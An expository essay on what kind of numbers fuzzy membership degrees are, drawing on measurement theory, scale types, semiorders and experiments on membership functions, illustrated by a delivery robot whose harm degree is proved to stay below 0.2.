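# What kind of numbers membership degrees are, and what a proof about a degree of harm guarantees

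## Membership degrees and scales of measurement

Fuzzy set theory is a branch of mathematics for words without sharp boundaries, such as "tall", "young" or "harmful". Where an ordinary set either contains a thing or does not, a fuzzy set contains it to a degree, given by a number from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Engineers use these numbers in control systems and in software that sorts cases into classes, and logicians have built systems of reasoning on them. Someone who applies them to harm can prove statements like "the harm degree of this machine's behaviour stays below 0.2". How much we can conclude from such a proof depends on what kind of number 0.2 is. It might behave like a weight in kilograms or like a place in a queue, and the arithmetic that makes sense for weights makes little sense for places in a queue. Measurement theory, a field shared by mathematicians, physicists and psychologists,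 provides tools for telling these cases apart.

### Fuzzy sets

*Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) begins with the class of animals. Dogs and birds clearly belong to it and rocks clearly do not, but starfish and bacteria are harder to place. Zadeh proposed describing such a class, which he called a fuzzy set, by a membership function f. This function assigns every object x a number f(x) between 0 and 1, called the membership degree of x. If f takes only the values 0 and 1, the fuzzy set is an ordinary set.

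Zadeh's numerical example was the set of numbers much greater than 1. He suggested a degree of 0.01 for the number 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500, and called this a "precise, albeit subjective" characterization. The degrees are precise, but nothing in the definition would lead a second person to choose 0.2 rather than 0.3 for the number 10. In a footnote, Zadeh remarked that the degrees could come from any suitable partially ordered set (a collection in which some elements rank above others and some pairs may have no ranking). He said he used the interval from 0 to 1 because it was convenient and sufficient for his purposes.

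He also extended the usual set operations to fuzzy sets. A case's degree of membership in the union of two fuzzy sets is the larger of its degrees in the two sets, and its degree in their intersection is the smaller. Its degree in the complement of a set is 1 minus its degree in that set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* (2016) describes the counterpart in logic, where a sentence such as "Petr is young" has a degree of truth, and the degrees of simple sentences determine the degree of any compound built from them.

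Membership degrees are not probabilities, though they look like them. A bruised foot can be harmful to degree 0.2 even when nobody is uncertain about anything. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2026) distinguish the two mathematically in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, where they use membership degrees for how far a decision maker counts a state of the world as possible at all. Probabilities over a list of states must add up to 1, so changing one means changing at least one other. Membership degrees have no such constraint, so one can ask what would change if one state's degree rose from 0.3 to 0.5 while the rest stayed the same.

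### A delivery robot with a proved bound

Suppose a company builds a robot that carries parcels through an office building. Its designers give each of five kinds of outcome a harm degree, meaning its membership degree in the fuzzy set "harmful". No harm gets 0, a scraped wall 0.1, a bruised foot 0.2, a broken wrist 0.6 and a death 1. They then model the robot and its surroundings mathematically and prove that, in the model, the harm degree always stays below 0.2.

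The building manager has to decide whether to let the robot in. The theorem alone does not show that the worst the robot can do is less than a third as bad as breaking somebody's wrist, or that a competitor's robot with a proved bound of 0.1 would be twice as safe. The manager could easily draw both conclusions by treating 0.2 like 0.2 kilograms, but they depend on some further fact about where the numbers came from.

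### From comparisons to numbers

The representational theory of measurement starts with relations that people can observe among things, then assigns numbers to the things to represent those relations. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe this as recoding observations in familiar mathematical structures, and they warn users not to infer more from the numbers than the coding put into them.

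Weighing is the standard case. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, set it out with a pan balance. Two objects go into the two pans. If one pan drops, the object in it has the greater mass, and if neither drops, the two are equivalent in mass. That gives an order. Putting two objects into the same pan gives a way of combining them, which the literature calls concatenation. So far there are no numbers. The question is whether one can assign a positive number m(x) to every object x such that

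- x is at least as heavy as y exactly when m(x) ≥ m(y), and
- x and y together in one pan have the number m(x) + m(y).

Hermann von Helmholtz gave conditions under which this works in 1887, and the mathematician Otto Hölder improved them in 1901. The order must cover every pair of objects and be transitive, which means that if x is at least as heavy as y, and y as z, then x is at least as heavy as z. Adding the same object to both pans must not change which one drops. When three objects go into a pan, it must not matter which two are combined first. Two objects together must outweigh either alone. No object may be infinitely heavier than another, so enough copies of a pebble will outweigh any boulder. A further condition guarantees a supply of small objects. A theorem that derives the existence of suitable numbers from conditions like these is called a representation theorem. Its premises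 are about objects and balances, and an experiment could refute most of them.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, say that measurement in general requires a mapping from identifiable things, such as weights, persons or sounds, to real numbers. Under this mapping, a relation must hold among the things exactly when a corresponding relation holds among their numbers. They add that for any finite collection of things, some numerical system always has the same structure, so a representation is worth having only if its numerical relations are simple and familiar, such as ≥ and +.

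A uniqueness theorem then shows how much choice remains in assigning the numbers. For mass, the only choice is the unit. If one assignment meets both conditions on the balance, the others that meet them are exactly those obtained by multiplying all its numbers by the same positive constant. Suppes and Zinnes give the example that "Stendhal weighed 150 on a certain day in 1839" has no clear meaning until someone names the unit, whereas the claim that he weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen has a clear meaning in any unit. Changing from pounds to kilograms is an admissible transformation, a renumbering that represents the same facts equally well.

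A scale's uniqueness is always relative to the numerical relations chosen, and that choice is partly free. Narens and Luce's example is velocity in the theory of relativity. Physicists could represent the combining of two velocities by plain addition, but then the speed of light would have the value infinity. They prefer numbers between 0 and c, the speed of light, because this keeps velocity proportional to distance divided by time, and they combine u and v by the formula (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²). With c set to 1, velocities of 0.6 and 0.6 combine to about 0.88. A bounded scale can therefore carry as much structure as an unbounded one, but someone has to identify the operation it represents, as physicists have done for velocities.

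### Types of scale

The classification of scales by their admissible transformations grew out of a dispute about measuring loudness. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, appointed in 1932, debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and its nineteen members ended in disagreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered the committee, which had used his own loudness scale as its test case. He counted any assignment of numerals to things by a consistent rule as measurement, and classified scales by how the numerals could be changed and still serve their purpose. This gave him four types, the nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales. The numerals on a nominal scale are only labels, like those on football shirts, and such scales have no bearing on degrees. Stevens classed counting as a ratio scale. Suppes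 and Zinnes gave it a type of its own, the absolute scale, because a person who counts seven people in a room has no unit to choose.

| Scale | Admissible transformations | What they all preserve | Physical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | order | Mohs hardness of minerals |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a positive | order and ratios of differences | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
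| Ratio | x → ax, with a positive | ratios of the values themselves | mass |
| Absolute | none except x → x | the number itself | the number of people in a room |

The scale at the top of the table allows a very wide choice of numbers. Mineralogists assign Mohs numbers by a scratch test, in which the mineral that scratches the other is harder and gets the higher number. If four minerals had the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7, then −5, 5, 289 and 993 would record the test results just as accurately.

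Stevens's typology is disputed. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson criticize its use, especially in the design of statistical software. Measurement theorists such as Luce keep the scale types but object that Stevens never explained why these groups of transformations arise and not others. They also object that he relied on intuition to judge whether an empirical procedure yields a ratio scale, which Narens and Luce insist can be shown only by explicit axioms about the procedure.

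*Measurement Scales on the Continuum* (Luce and Narens, 1987) describes a later result that supplies part of the missing explanation. It concerns continuous attributes that meet two conditions. First, the attribute must be homogeneous, which means that no object stands out from the others by its properties. Mass is homogeneous, since no particular mass is special. Second, a symmetry of the structure must be completely determined by what it does to some finite number of objects. Only three scale types are then possible: ratio, interval, and a rare one in between. Ordinal scales fail the second condition.

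Narens and Luce point out that probability is not homogeneous, because the certain event stands out by being at least as likely as every other event. The same is true of harm degrees if "no harm at all" is a real bottom and "fully harmful" a real top. In that case, showing that harm degrees carry more than an order would not establish that they form an interval or a ratio scale, because the theorem behind that inference does not cover attributes with a top and a bottom. The cases strictly between the two ends may still be as regular as masses are, but someone would have to show it.

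People who work with membership degrees can at least state which scale they assume, as Dominitz and Manski do. The abstract part of their theory needs only an ordinal scale. The later part, which weights the welfare from each state by the state's membership degree, needs a ratio scale with a finite upper bound. They note that setting this bound at 1 just simplifies the notation.

### Meaningful statements

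Admissible transformations also give a test for separating facts about things from side effects of the numbering. Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays constant under every admissible transformation of its numbers. Suppose yesterday's maximum temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110. Today's maximum is then 1.10 times yesterday's. In Celsius the maxima are 37.8 and 43.3 and the ratio is 1.15, so the statement is false, although the weather is the same. Converting to Celsius does not change ratios of differences. If the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second on both scales.

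The test applies to whole statements, so some statements that involve addition pass it and others fail. For temperatures on an interval scale, it is meaningful to say that the mean maximum was higher in January than in February, even though a mean involves a sum, but it is meaningless to say that Monday's and Tuesday's maxima add up to more than Wednesday's.

How far we can rely on the invariance test is less settled than its wide use suggests. Suppes and Zinnes grant that one could well argue that invariance is necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness, and Narens and Luce think it is far from clear when invariance is an adequate criterion. Stevens himself did not want to outlaw averaging ordinal data, which in his experience often led to fruitful results, but he asked for caution with the conclusions. His tolerance suits exploratory research, where a later study can correct a bad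 average, better than it suits a safety claim that someone is about to act on.

Squaring every harm degree in the robot example changes the five values to 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.36 and 1. Their order stays the same, so a broken wrist is still more harmful than a bruised foot. The steps from bruised foot to broken wrist and from broken wrist to death were both 0.4, but they are now 0.32 and 0.64. A broken wrist was three times as harmful as a bruised foot and is now nine times as harmful. If squaring is admissible, the claims about steps and multiples are not claims about harm. If only renumberings of the form ax + b are admissible, the two steps remain equal, but the factor of three can change. For example, replacing every x with 0.5x + 0.5 moves the bruised foot to 0.6 and the broken wrist to 0.8, which gives a ratio of 1.33.

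Defining harm degrees to run from 0 to 1 does not fix the values in between. Squaring every degree, for example, keeps 0 and 1 in place and changes all the others. The Celsius scale also has two fixed points, the freezing and boiling points of water, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Fixed ends do help once somebody has established that differences in harm are comparable. The degrees can then be renumbered only by a function of the form ax + b, and the only such function that keeps both ends in place changes nothing. A degree of 0.6 for a broken wrist then means six tenths of the way from no harm to death.

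### The scale behind the bound

What the building manager can conclude from the proof depends on the type of scale. If only the order of the designers' numbers is meaningful, the designers could have used the same proof about the same outcomes to advertise a harm degree below 0.04, by publishing the squares, or below about 0.58, by publishing the cube roots. A manager who finds 0.04 reassuring and 0.58 alarming is then reacting to a choice of numerals. If the numbers form a ratio scale, "less than a third as bad as a broken wrist" is a real finding, but the scale also implies that a death is exactly ten times as harmful as a scraped wall, which the designers may not have intended. If 0.2 were the share of a panel who call a bruised foot harmful, the scale would be absolute, and the number would be a fact about the panel.

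The five numbers alone cannot settle which of these readings is right. Suppes and Zinnes state that to determine a scale type, one must know not only the numerical assignment but also which relations among the things the numbers represent are being captured, and which relations among numbers capture them. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, distinguishes the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of constructing procedures to estimate its magnitudes. He complains that psychologists adopted a definition of measurement that draws attention away from the scientific task. The robot's designers have skipped that task too. They assigned 0.6 to a broken wrist without saying what anyone would have to observe about wrists, feet and walls for 0.6 to be right and 0.5 wrong. Psychologists' experiments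 on membership judgements bear on this question, but any answer has to start with the simplest observation available, somebody's judgement that one outcome is more harmful than another.

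## What comparisons of more and less harmful establish

Suppose the robot's designers start again and collect only comparisons. They show a safety engineer two outcomes at a time and ask whether one is at least as harmful as the other. If the engineer judges a broken wrist to be at least as harmful as a bruised foot, but not the reverse, the broken wrist counts as more harmful. If the engineer judges each to be at least as harmful as the other, they count as equally harmful.

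### From an order to numbers

Numbers can represent comparisons of harm between outcomes on a finite list if the comparisons meet two conditions. Completeness requires that of any two outcomes, at least one is at least as harmful as the other. Transitivity requires that if x is at least as harmful as y, and y is at least as harmful as z, then x is at least as harmful as z. If both conditions hold, some function f gives every outcome a number, with f(x) ≥ f(y) exactly when x is at least as harmful as y. The conditions are also necessary, because the relation ≥ between real numbers is complete and transitive.

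To build f, we sort the outcomes into groups of equally harmful ones. The two conditions guarantee that every outcome falls in exactly one group and that the groups can be ranked from least to most harmful. We number the groups in that order, starting with 0, and divide each number by the highest. The robot's five outcomes then get 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The bruised foot is now at 0.5, while the designers put it at 0.2, and the engineer's answers fit the designers' numbers and these equally well.

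Suppes and Zinnes prove the same result for a countably infinite collection, one whose members can be put in an endless list. They number the items in list order, starting with 0 for the first. If the nth item ranks above everything before it, it gets n, and if it ranks below everything before it, it gets −n. Otherwise it gets a fraction between the numbers of the earlier items ranked just below and just above it, and such a fraction always exists. A designer who later adds a sprained ankle between the bruised foot and the broken wrist can likewise give it any number between 0.2 and 0.6, since they all fit the comparisons equally well.

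A model in which the robot's speed varies continuously can have uncountably many outcomes, too many for any list. A representation then requires a further condition. There must be a countable set of outcomes that is order-dense, which means that whenever one outcome is more harmful than another and neither belongs to the set, some member of the set lies between them. (Fractions play this role among the real numbers.)

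Some sensible-sounding orders fail this condition. Suppose every outcome combines an injury with some property damage, both varying continuously, and the designers insist that a worse injury always makes a worse outcome, with damage only breaking ties. Suppes and Zinnes give this dictionary-style order as the classical counterexample and leave the proof as an exercise. At each level of injury, an outcome with little damage and an outcome with much damage would need different numbers, and some fraction would lie between them. The gaps for different injuries could not overlap, so each injury level would need its own fraction. But there are uncountably many injury levels and only countably many fractions. Under these assumptions, a rule that puts human safety absolutely first cannot be expressed as a degree of harm.

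If a representation exists, the comparisons determine it up to a strictly increasing renumbering. Suppose f and g both represent the engineer's answers. Outcomes with the same f-number are equally harmful, so they also have the same g-number, and an outcome with a higher f-number always has a higher g-number. So g is a strictly increasing renumbering of f. Conversely, any strictly increasing renumbering of f preserves every comparison. Degrees of harm based only on comparisons therefore form an ordinal scale. The proved bound of 0.2 then means that, in the model, the robot never does anything as harmful as bruising a foot.

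### Harms that nobody can rank

The engineer may be unable to compare every pair of harms. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2023) quotes Derek Parfit, who held that when two painful ordeals differ greatly in length and intensity, there are no precise truths about which is worse. Suppose the robot's alarm can leave a bystander with permanent ringing in the ears. An engineer might refuse to call this either more or less harmful than a broken wrist.

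The two may not be equally harmful even if neither is more harmful than the other. Philosophers test for equality with the small improvement argument. In Ruth Chang's version, a career as a clarinettist is neither better nor worse than one as a lawyer. If the two were equally good, a ten-dollar raise for the clarinettist would make the musical career better, and it seems reasonable to deny that it does. Likewise, if the broken wrist and the ringing were equally harmful, adding a scraped elbow to the wrist would make that combination more harmful than the ringing. An engineer who rejects that conclusion has ruled out "more", "less" and "equally", so completeness fails. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contains the objection that this reasoning does not distinguish real incomparability from a comparison that is merely vague.

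*Instances of Indeterminacy* (Piggins and Salles 2007) surveys ways of treating such cases, using a device from the philosopher John Broome. The device compares one fixed outcome, such as the broken wrist, with a series of others, such as ringing that runs from barely audible to unbearable. The faintest ringing is less harmful than the wrist and the loudest is more harmful. Between them is a zone where no answer seems right. No ringing in this zone can be exactly as harmful as the wrist. If one were, any louder ringing would be more harmful than the wrist and any fainter ringing less harmful, so the zone would contain only that one loudness.

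The traditional treatment is an incomplete ordering. Inside the zone, it is false that either the ringing or the wrist is more harmful, and false that they are equally harmful. Chang instead proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par". She argues that a slight change in an outcome cannot make it incomparable, so a series of slight changes that starts with comparable cases contains only comparable cases. Piggins and Salles answer that if "comparable" is vague, her argument is another instance of the paradox of the heap, in which one grain never seems to make a difference.

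Broome thinks the whole zone is vague. He argues from a "collapsing principle", which says that if it is false that y is more harmful than x, and not false that x is more harmful than y, then x is more harmful than y. If the zone had a blurred upper edge, it would be neither true nor false that a ringing on that edge is more harmful than the wrist. On the traditional treatment, it is false that the wrist is more harmful than the ringing. The principle then implies that the ringing is more harmful, which contradicts the claim that this is neither true nor false. So the traditional treatment cannot allow the zone a blurred edge.

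Dorr and colleagues reject the collapsing principle with a counterexample. Sculptors are soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not determinately false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The principle therefore implies that the statue is heavier, but whether it is heavier is still indeterminate.

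They nevertheless defend completeness for every comparative in ordinary language, citing how people reason. From "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" we readily infer that Kyle's is better, an inference that would fail if the papers were incomparable. The same inference sounds just as natural with "harmful". This is good evidence about the logic of the word, but it does not help the engineer much. They accept that comparatives are often vague, so the wrist and the ringing could be comparable without anyone being able to tell which is more harmful.

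### Weatherson on "truer"

If the bruised foot's 0.2 is a degree of truth, then "a bruised foot is harmful" is true to degree 0.2. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe objects that such numbers are falsely precise. Weatherson (2003), in *Review of “Theories of Vagueness”*, paraphrases her as arguing that if there is no fact about whether "Kylie is happy" is true, there is also no fact about whether it is true to degree 0.314. He suggests in reply that one might drop the degrees and keep only the relation "at least as true as".

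Weatherson (2005), in *True, Truer, Truest*, develops such a theory. Some sentences are truer than others, but "truer" does not arrange them all in one line, so real numbers cannot represent it. He argues that the following five claims cannot all hold:

- Of any two sentences, one is truer than the other or they are equally true.
- "A and B" is no truer than A and no truer than B, and it is at least as true as any other sentence of which both these things hold.
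- Negation reverses the order, so if A is at least as true as B, "not B" is at least as true as "not A".
- Contradictions are completely false.
- Some sentences are neither completely true nor completely false.

Let A be "a bruised foot is harmful", and suppose it is one of the in-between sentences. If any two sentences can be ranked, either A is at least as true as "not A" or "not A" is at least as true as A. In the first case, "not A" is no truer than A and no truer than itself, so it is no truer than "A and not A". But "A and not A" is completely false, so "not A" is completely false too, and A is completely true. In the second case, the same steps make A completely false. Either way, A is not in between, which contradicts the supposition.

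Weatherson gives up the claim that any two sentences can be ranked. Zadeh's rules are instead inconsistent with the claim about contradictions, because they make "a bruised foot is harmful and not harmful" true to degree 0.2. Weatherson finds this hard to accept, and cites Timothy Williamson's example of a man waking up, where "he is awake and he is not awake" would be half true at some point. Piggins and Salles are less troubled. They point out that someone who has already abandoned the idea that every sentence is either true or false has no obvious reason to insist on this law.

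Weatherson also uses borderline cases of borderline cases to argue against treating it as settled that "truer" ranks every pair of sentences. If that were settled, every sentence would definitely be either as true as "0 = 0" or less true. There would then be a sharp line between fully harmful outcomes and borderline ones, but he thinks some outcomes are borderline between the two.

The five-claim argument is less of a problem for the robot than it might seem, because it leaves a sentence and its own negation unranked, and the engineer never has to compare those. Sentences of the same form, such as "a bruised foot is harmful" and "a broken wrist is harmful", could still all be ranked in a single order. Comparisons between different words are less secure. Elizabeth Harman objected to Weatherson that if France is barely close to being hexagonal, and George Washington is close to a clear case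 of honesty, then "George Washington is honest" should be truer than "France is hexagonal". On Weatherson's theory, the two sentences are incomparable if "honest" and "hexagonal" can be made precise independently. He replies that Harman's intuition depends on already assuming that "truer" puts all sentences in a single order. If he is right, a company cannot assume that 0.2 for "harmful" and 0.3 for "unfair" belong on a common scale.

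### A family of functions

An order that is transitive but incomplete still has a numerical representation, but it uses a family of functions instead of just one. One outcome is at least as harmful as another exactly when every function in the family gives it at least as high a number. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, call the requirements for such families "surprisingly weak", except where the family has to be finite.

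We can always construct such a family. For each outcome z, it contains the function that gives 1 to every outcome at least as harmful as z and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as harmful as y, x never scores lower than y, because the relation is transitive. If x is not at least as harmful as y, the function for y gives 1 to y and 0 to x.

For the robot, two functions are enough to leave the wrist and the ringing unranked:

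| Outcome | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Bruised foot | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Broken wrist | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ringing in the ears | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Death | 1 | 1 |

Amartya Sen treats economic inequality in this way, ranking one distribution of income as more unequal than another only when all the relevant measures agree. Supervaluation theory, which Piggins and Salles also describe, similarly counts a vague statement as true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise. When the functions disagree, the statement that one thing is more harmful than another is false under an incomplete ordering and neither true nor false under supervaluation. The building manager cannot rely on the statement in either case.

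When a family of functions represents harm, a single number has no meaning by itself. "Harm degree below 0.5" is true of the ringing on one function and false on the other. Each function can also be renumbered separately, so 0.2 on one is unrelated to 0.2 on the other until someone calibrates both against the same reference case, such as the bruised foot.

The designers could still publish a single function that gives every more harmful outcome a higher number, but it would also rank pairs that the engineer left unranked. Suppose the robot sometimes reads a medical label aloud and reveals a colleague's illness, and the designers assign this 0.15 although nobody can rank it against a bruised foot. The bound of 0.2 may still be provable, but the manager can no longer infer from it that everything the robot does is less harmful than bruising a foot.

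### Differences too small to notice

Transitivity is also doubtful. It implies that if x is just as harmful as y, and y just as harmful as z, then x is just as harmful as z. But a listener may judge tone a to be just as loud as tone b, and b just as loud as c, and still find a definitely louder than c. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, introduced a structure for such judgements in the theory of preference, where economists had generally assumed that indifference is transitive.

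Suppose an engineer compares five bruises that are 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 millimetres wide, and notices a difference in harm only when the widths differ by more than 3 millimetres. Each bruise seems as harmful as the next one in size, but the 24-millimetre bruise seems more harmful than the 20-millimetre one. So no function can give equal numbers to every pair that seems equally harmful and a higher number to every outcome that seems more harmful. If the designers insisted on equal numbers for outcomes that seem equally harmful, all five bruises would get the same number, and a long enough series of small steps would give that number to a crushed leg too.

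What works is a function with a threshold. Give the bruises 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18, and let x count as noticeably more harmful than y exactly when f(x) is greater than f(y) + 0.03. Suppes and Zinnes present a theorem by Dana Scott and Suppes, which guarantees such a function, with one constant threshold, for any finite collection of outcomes that meets three conditions:

- No outcome is noticeably more harmful than itself.
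- If a is noticeably more harmful than b, and c than d, then a is noticeably more harmful than d or c is noticeably more harmful than b.
- If a is noticeably more harmful than b, and b than c, then for any outcome d, either a is noticeably more harmful than d or d is noticeably more harmful than c.

A relation that meets these conditions is a semiorder. The last condition holds because a and c lie more than two thresholds apart, so no outcome is within one threshold of both. Indirect comparisons also give a full order of the bruises. The engineer cannot distinguish the 20- and 22-millimetre bruises directly, but the 24-millimetre bruise is noticeably worse than the 20-millimetre bruise and not noticeably worse than the 22-millimetre one, so the 22-millimetre bruise ranks as more harmful than the 20-millimetre one.

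Semiorders also complicate the small improvement argument. The ringing might seem no better or worse than the broken wrist, with or without the scraped elbow, because it lies within one threshold of both. A longer series can distinguish this threshold effect from incomparability. The series could start with the broken wrist, then add a bruised foot, and then a dislocated shoulder, with each addition making the outcome noticeably worse. If the engineer still cannot rank the ringing against either end of the series, the engineer's answers violate the last condition, and a threshold alone cannot explain them.

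A manager who wants a guarantee that everything the robot does is noticeably less harmful than a bruised foot needs to know the threshold as well as the proved bound. An outcome at 0.19 satisfies "below 0.2", but the engineer cannot distinguish its harm from that of a bruised foot. With a threshold of 0.03, the designers would have to prove a bound of 0.17 to give that guarantee.

The admissible renumberings also change. The numbers 0.10, 0.11, 0.135, 0.145 and 0.17 represent the same judgements about the bruises with the same threshold, so the judgements still don't fix the sizes of the individual steps. But squaring can now fail. Suppose the engineer notices the difference between outcomes at 0.10 and 0.14 but not between two others at 0.90 and 0.92. After squaring, the noticed gap is 0.0096 and the unnoticed one is 0.0364, and no single threshold fits both. The engineer's failures to notice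 a difference therefore provide some rough information about how far apart harms are, which a perfectly discriminating judge's ranking would lack. Suppes and Zinnes describe the uniqueness problem for semiorders, which is to determine the admissible renumberings, as complicated and without an apparent simple solution.

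## Interval and ratio scales from judged differences and ratios

The building manager can't learn from a ranking of the robot's outcomes how much worse a broken wrist is than a bruised foot. To find out, the designers have to ask the safety engineer to compare the differences between pairs of outcomes, which is harder than ranking them. For example, they ask whether the step from a bruised foot to a broken wrist is greater than the step from a broken wrist to a death. The engineer still doesn't give any numbers, but if the answers meet certain conditions, they determine the harm degrees almost completely.

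### Comparing steps

Sancho-Royo and Verdegay (1999), in *Methods for the Construction of Membership Functions*, list the conditions under which such answers yield membership degrees. Measurement theorists call a set of answers that meets them an algebraic difference structure. If a→b stands for the step from outcome a to outcome b, the conditions are as follows:

- Any two steps can be compared, and the comparisons are transitive.
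- If a→b is at least as great as c→d, then d→c is at least as great as b→a.
- If a→b is at least as great as a′→b′, and b→c is at least as great as b′→c′, then a→c is at least as great as a′→c′.
- If a→b is at least as great as an upward step c→d, then some outcome x makes a→x equal to c→d, and some outcome y makes y→b equal to c→d.
- If a series of outcomes climbs by equal steps and never passes some fixed outcome, the series is finite.

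If all five hold, there is a function f for which a→b is at least as great as c→d exactly when f(b) − f(a) ≥ f(d) − f(c). Any other function that does this has the form αf + β, with α positive, so the degrees form an interval scale.

The third condition replaces the pan balance, since harms can't be combined in a pan as weights can. Instead, the step from a bruised foot to a broken wrist and the step from a broken wrist to death add up to the step from a bruised foot to death. The fourth condition supplies outcomes that serve as evenly spaced marks on a ruler. Suppose the engineer can find nine outcomes between no harm and death that divide the distance into ten equal steps. If no harm has degree 0 and death has degree 1, the outcomes in between get 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and a bruised foot gets 0.2 if it is as harmful as the second of them.

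Without those intermediate outcomes, many different sets of degrees fit the engineer's answers. Suppose the only outcomes are no harm, a bruised foot, a broken wrist and a death, and the engineer finds the two upper steps equal and the lowest step smaller than either. If no harm is 0 and death is 1, the wrist must lie halfway between the foot and death, but the foot can have any degree between 0 and one third. For example, the foot and wrist could be 0.2 and 0.6, or 0.05 and 0.525.

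Some views about harm rule out a difference structure. An engineer who cannot rank a broken wrist against permanent ringing in the ears also cannot compare the step between them with a step of zero size, which violates the first condition. Someone who thinks that no number of steps the size of a scraped wall could add up to a death rejects the last condition, called the Archimedean condition. Bilgiç (1996), in *The Archimedean assumption in fuzzy set theory*, questions whether this condition is valid for fuzzy sets in general.

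### The adjustable wooden man

Norwich and Türksen (1984), in *A model for the measurement of membership*, proved that membership degrees form an interval scale when the cases lie along a physical continuum, as heights do, and the conditions on steps hold. They defended this model by arguing that membership has no natural zero and that fuzziness can't be measured extensively, as weight is, by combining objects and adding their numbers.

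The first argument is convincing for "tall", since two men who are each tall to degree 0.6 do not combine into anything that is tall to degree 1.2. It is less obvious for "harmful", because two injuries do combine into a worse one. But injuries also interact. A broken right wrist may be less harmful than a broken ankle, but adding a broken left wrist to each could reverse the order, because the first victim then has no usable hand. Hölder's theorem requires that adding the same thing to both sides of a comparison never reverses the order, which is true of weights.

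The second argument, from Norwich and Türksen, is that people who are unsure what "tall" means cannot divide all heights exactly into not tall, partly tall and fully tall. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) reply in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* that this assumes a person gives the same answer every time. In practice the answers vary, and experimenters can locate the boundaries statistically, just as they locate the faintest sound someone can hear.

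Another, simpler reply is that an interval scale becomes a ratio scale once a single case definitely has degree 0, without anyone needing to know where the zero region ends. A parcel that arrives without incident seems to have degree 0 of harm, even if nobody can say how hard a bump has to be to be harmful.

In their experiment, Norwich and Türksen used a life-sized wooden man of adjustable height and a card house with adjustable dimensions. In direct rating, the subject looked at the man and moved a pointer along a line that ran from definitely not tall on the left to definitely tall on the right. In reverse rating, the experimenters set the pointer at random and the subject adjusted the man's height to match it. The subjects also did both tasks for how pleasing the house looked. They rated every stimulus at least nine times, and the experimenters used the averages. Norwich and Türksen reported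 that for all subjects the two procedures appeared to yield the same membership function, and that the subjects' judgements satisfied the conditions on steps.

The agreement between the two procedures is some evidence that the judgments were not arbitrary, because a person who moved the pointer arbitrarily would have trouble reproducing the same relation backwards. But Rapoport and colleagues point out that Norwich and Türksen did not publish detailed comparisons of the two procedures or detailed tests of the conditions. They add that the conditions concern comparisons of steps, so meeting them does not validate ratings of single figures. Differences calculated by subtracting one rating from another meet the first three conditions whatever the ratings were, so they cannot serve as a test.

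In later theoretical work, *Measurement of membership functions and their acquisition* (Türksen, 1991) concludes that membership is on an ordinal or an interval scale depending on which conditions the data support, allowing for random variation. *The measurement of membership by comparisons* (Marchant, 2004) gives theoretical foundations for both types and argues that the choice between them is not critical for choosing the functions that represent "and" and "or". Other researchers had defended every scale type from ordinal to absolute. According to Rapoport and colleagues, those researchers could not have settled the question by argument alone, because the scale type depends at least partly on the procedure that produced the numbers.

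### Spinners and probability words

A better test asks people to compare pairs. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) did this with words such as "doubtful", "probable" and "likely". Subjects saw two spinners with different chances of landing on a colour, and judged how much better a word described one chance than the other. In two experiments, their answers satisfied the measurement conditions well. The resulting membership degrees also predicted the subjects' judgements when they saw one spinner and compared two words. People differed a lot in what they meant by a word, but each person was consistent.

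Rapoport and colleagues then compared this procedure with direct rating. They paid 20 graduate students to judge five phrases each, with six spinners per phrase. The six spinners for "likely", for example, showed chances from 0.50 to 0.95. In the direct task, the students saw one spinner and moved an arrow to show how well the phrase described it. In the pair task, they saw two spinners and moved the arrow toward the one that the phrase described better. Six spinners require 15 comparisons per phrase. In a third task, the students only ranked the six spinners.

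All three tasks gave stable results, with an average correlation of 0.86 between the two sessions for each task. The direct and pair tasks usually produced curves of the same shape but with different values. Out of 100 pairs of curves, the direct curve lay above the pair curve in 52 cases and below it in 11. The students' rankings agreed somewhat better with the pair task (average correlation 0.88) than with direct rating (0.82), and this was true for 15 of the 20 students.

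In the robot example, an engineer could therefore give higher harm degrees when rating each outcome on a slider than when comparing pairs of outcomes. The same outcome might get 0.22 from the slider and 0.18 from the comparisons. Rapoport and colleagues consider two explanations. A word's meaning might change with the method of questioning, or it might stay roughly fixed while some methods distort it more than others. They find the second explanation more sensible but say they cannot decide between the two from their data.

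Even the finding that one curve lies above another needs more than an interval scale. If each curve could be renumbered with its own ax + b, one could always lift the lower curve above the higher one. The researchers therefore assumed that the same a and b apply to all of a student's curves. They call this assumption untestable, but defend it on the grounds that the results make sense.

The students' answers also bear on squaring, which only changes the numerals on an ordinal scale because it keeps the degrees in the same order. Zadeh had suggested that "very" squares a membership degree, so an outcome that is harmful to degree 0.2 would be very harmful to degree 0.04. Rapoport and colleagues could test this on ten students whose curves for the plain word only rose or only fell, and the answers of seven fitted Zadeh's model. For those seven, squaring did more than change the numerals, because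 it turned the curve for "likely" into one like the curve for "very likely".

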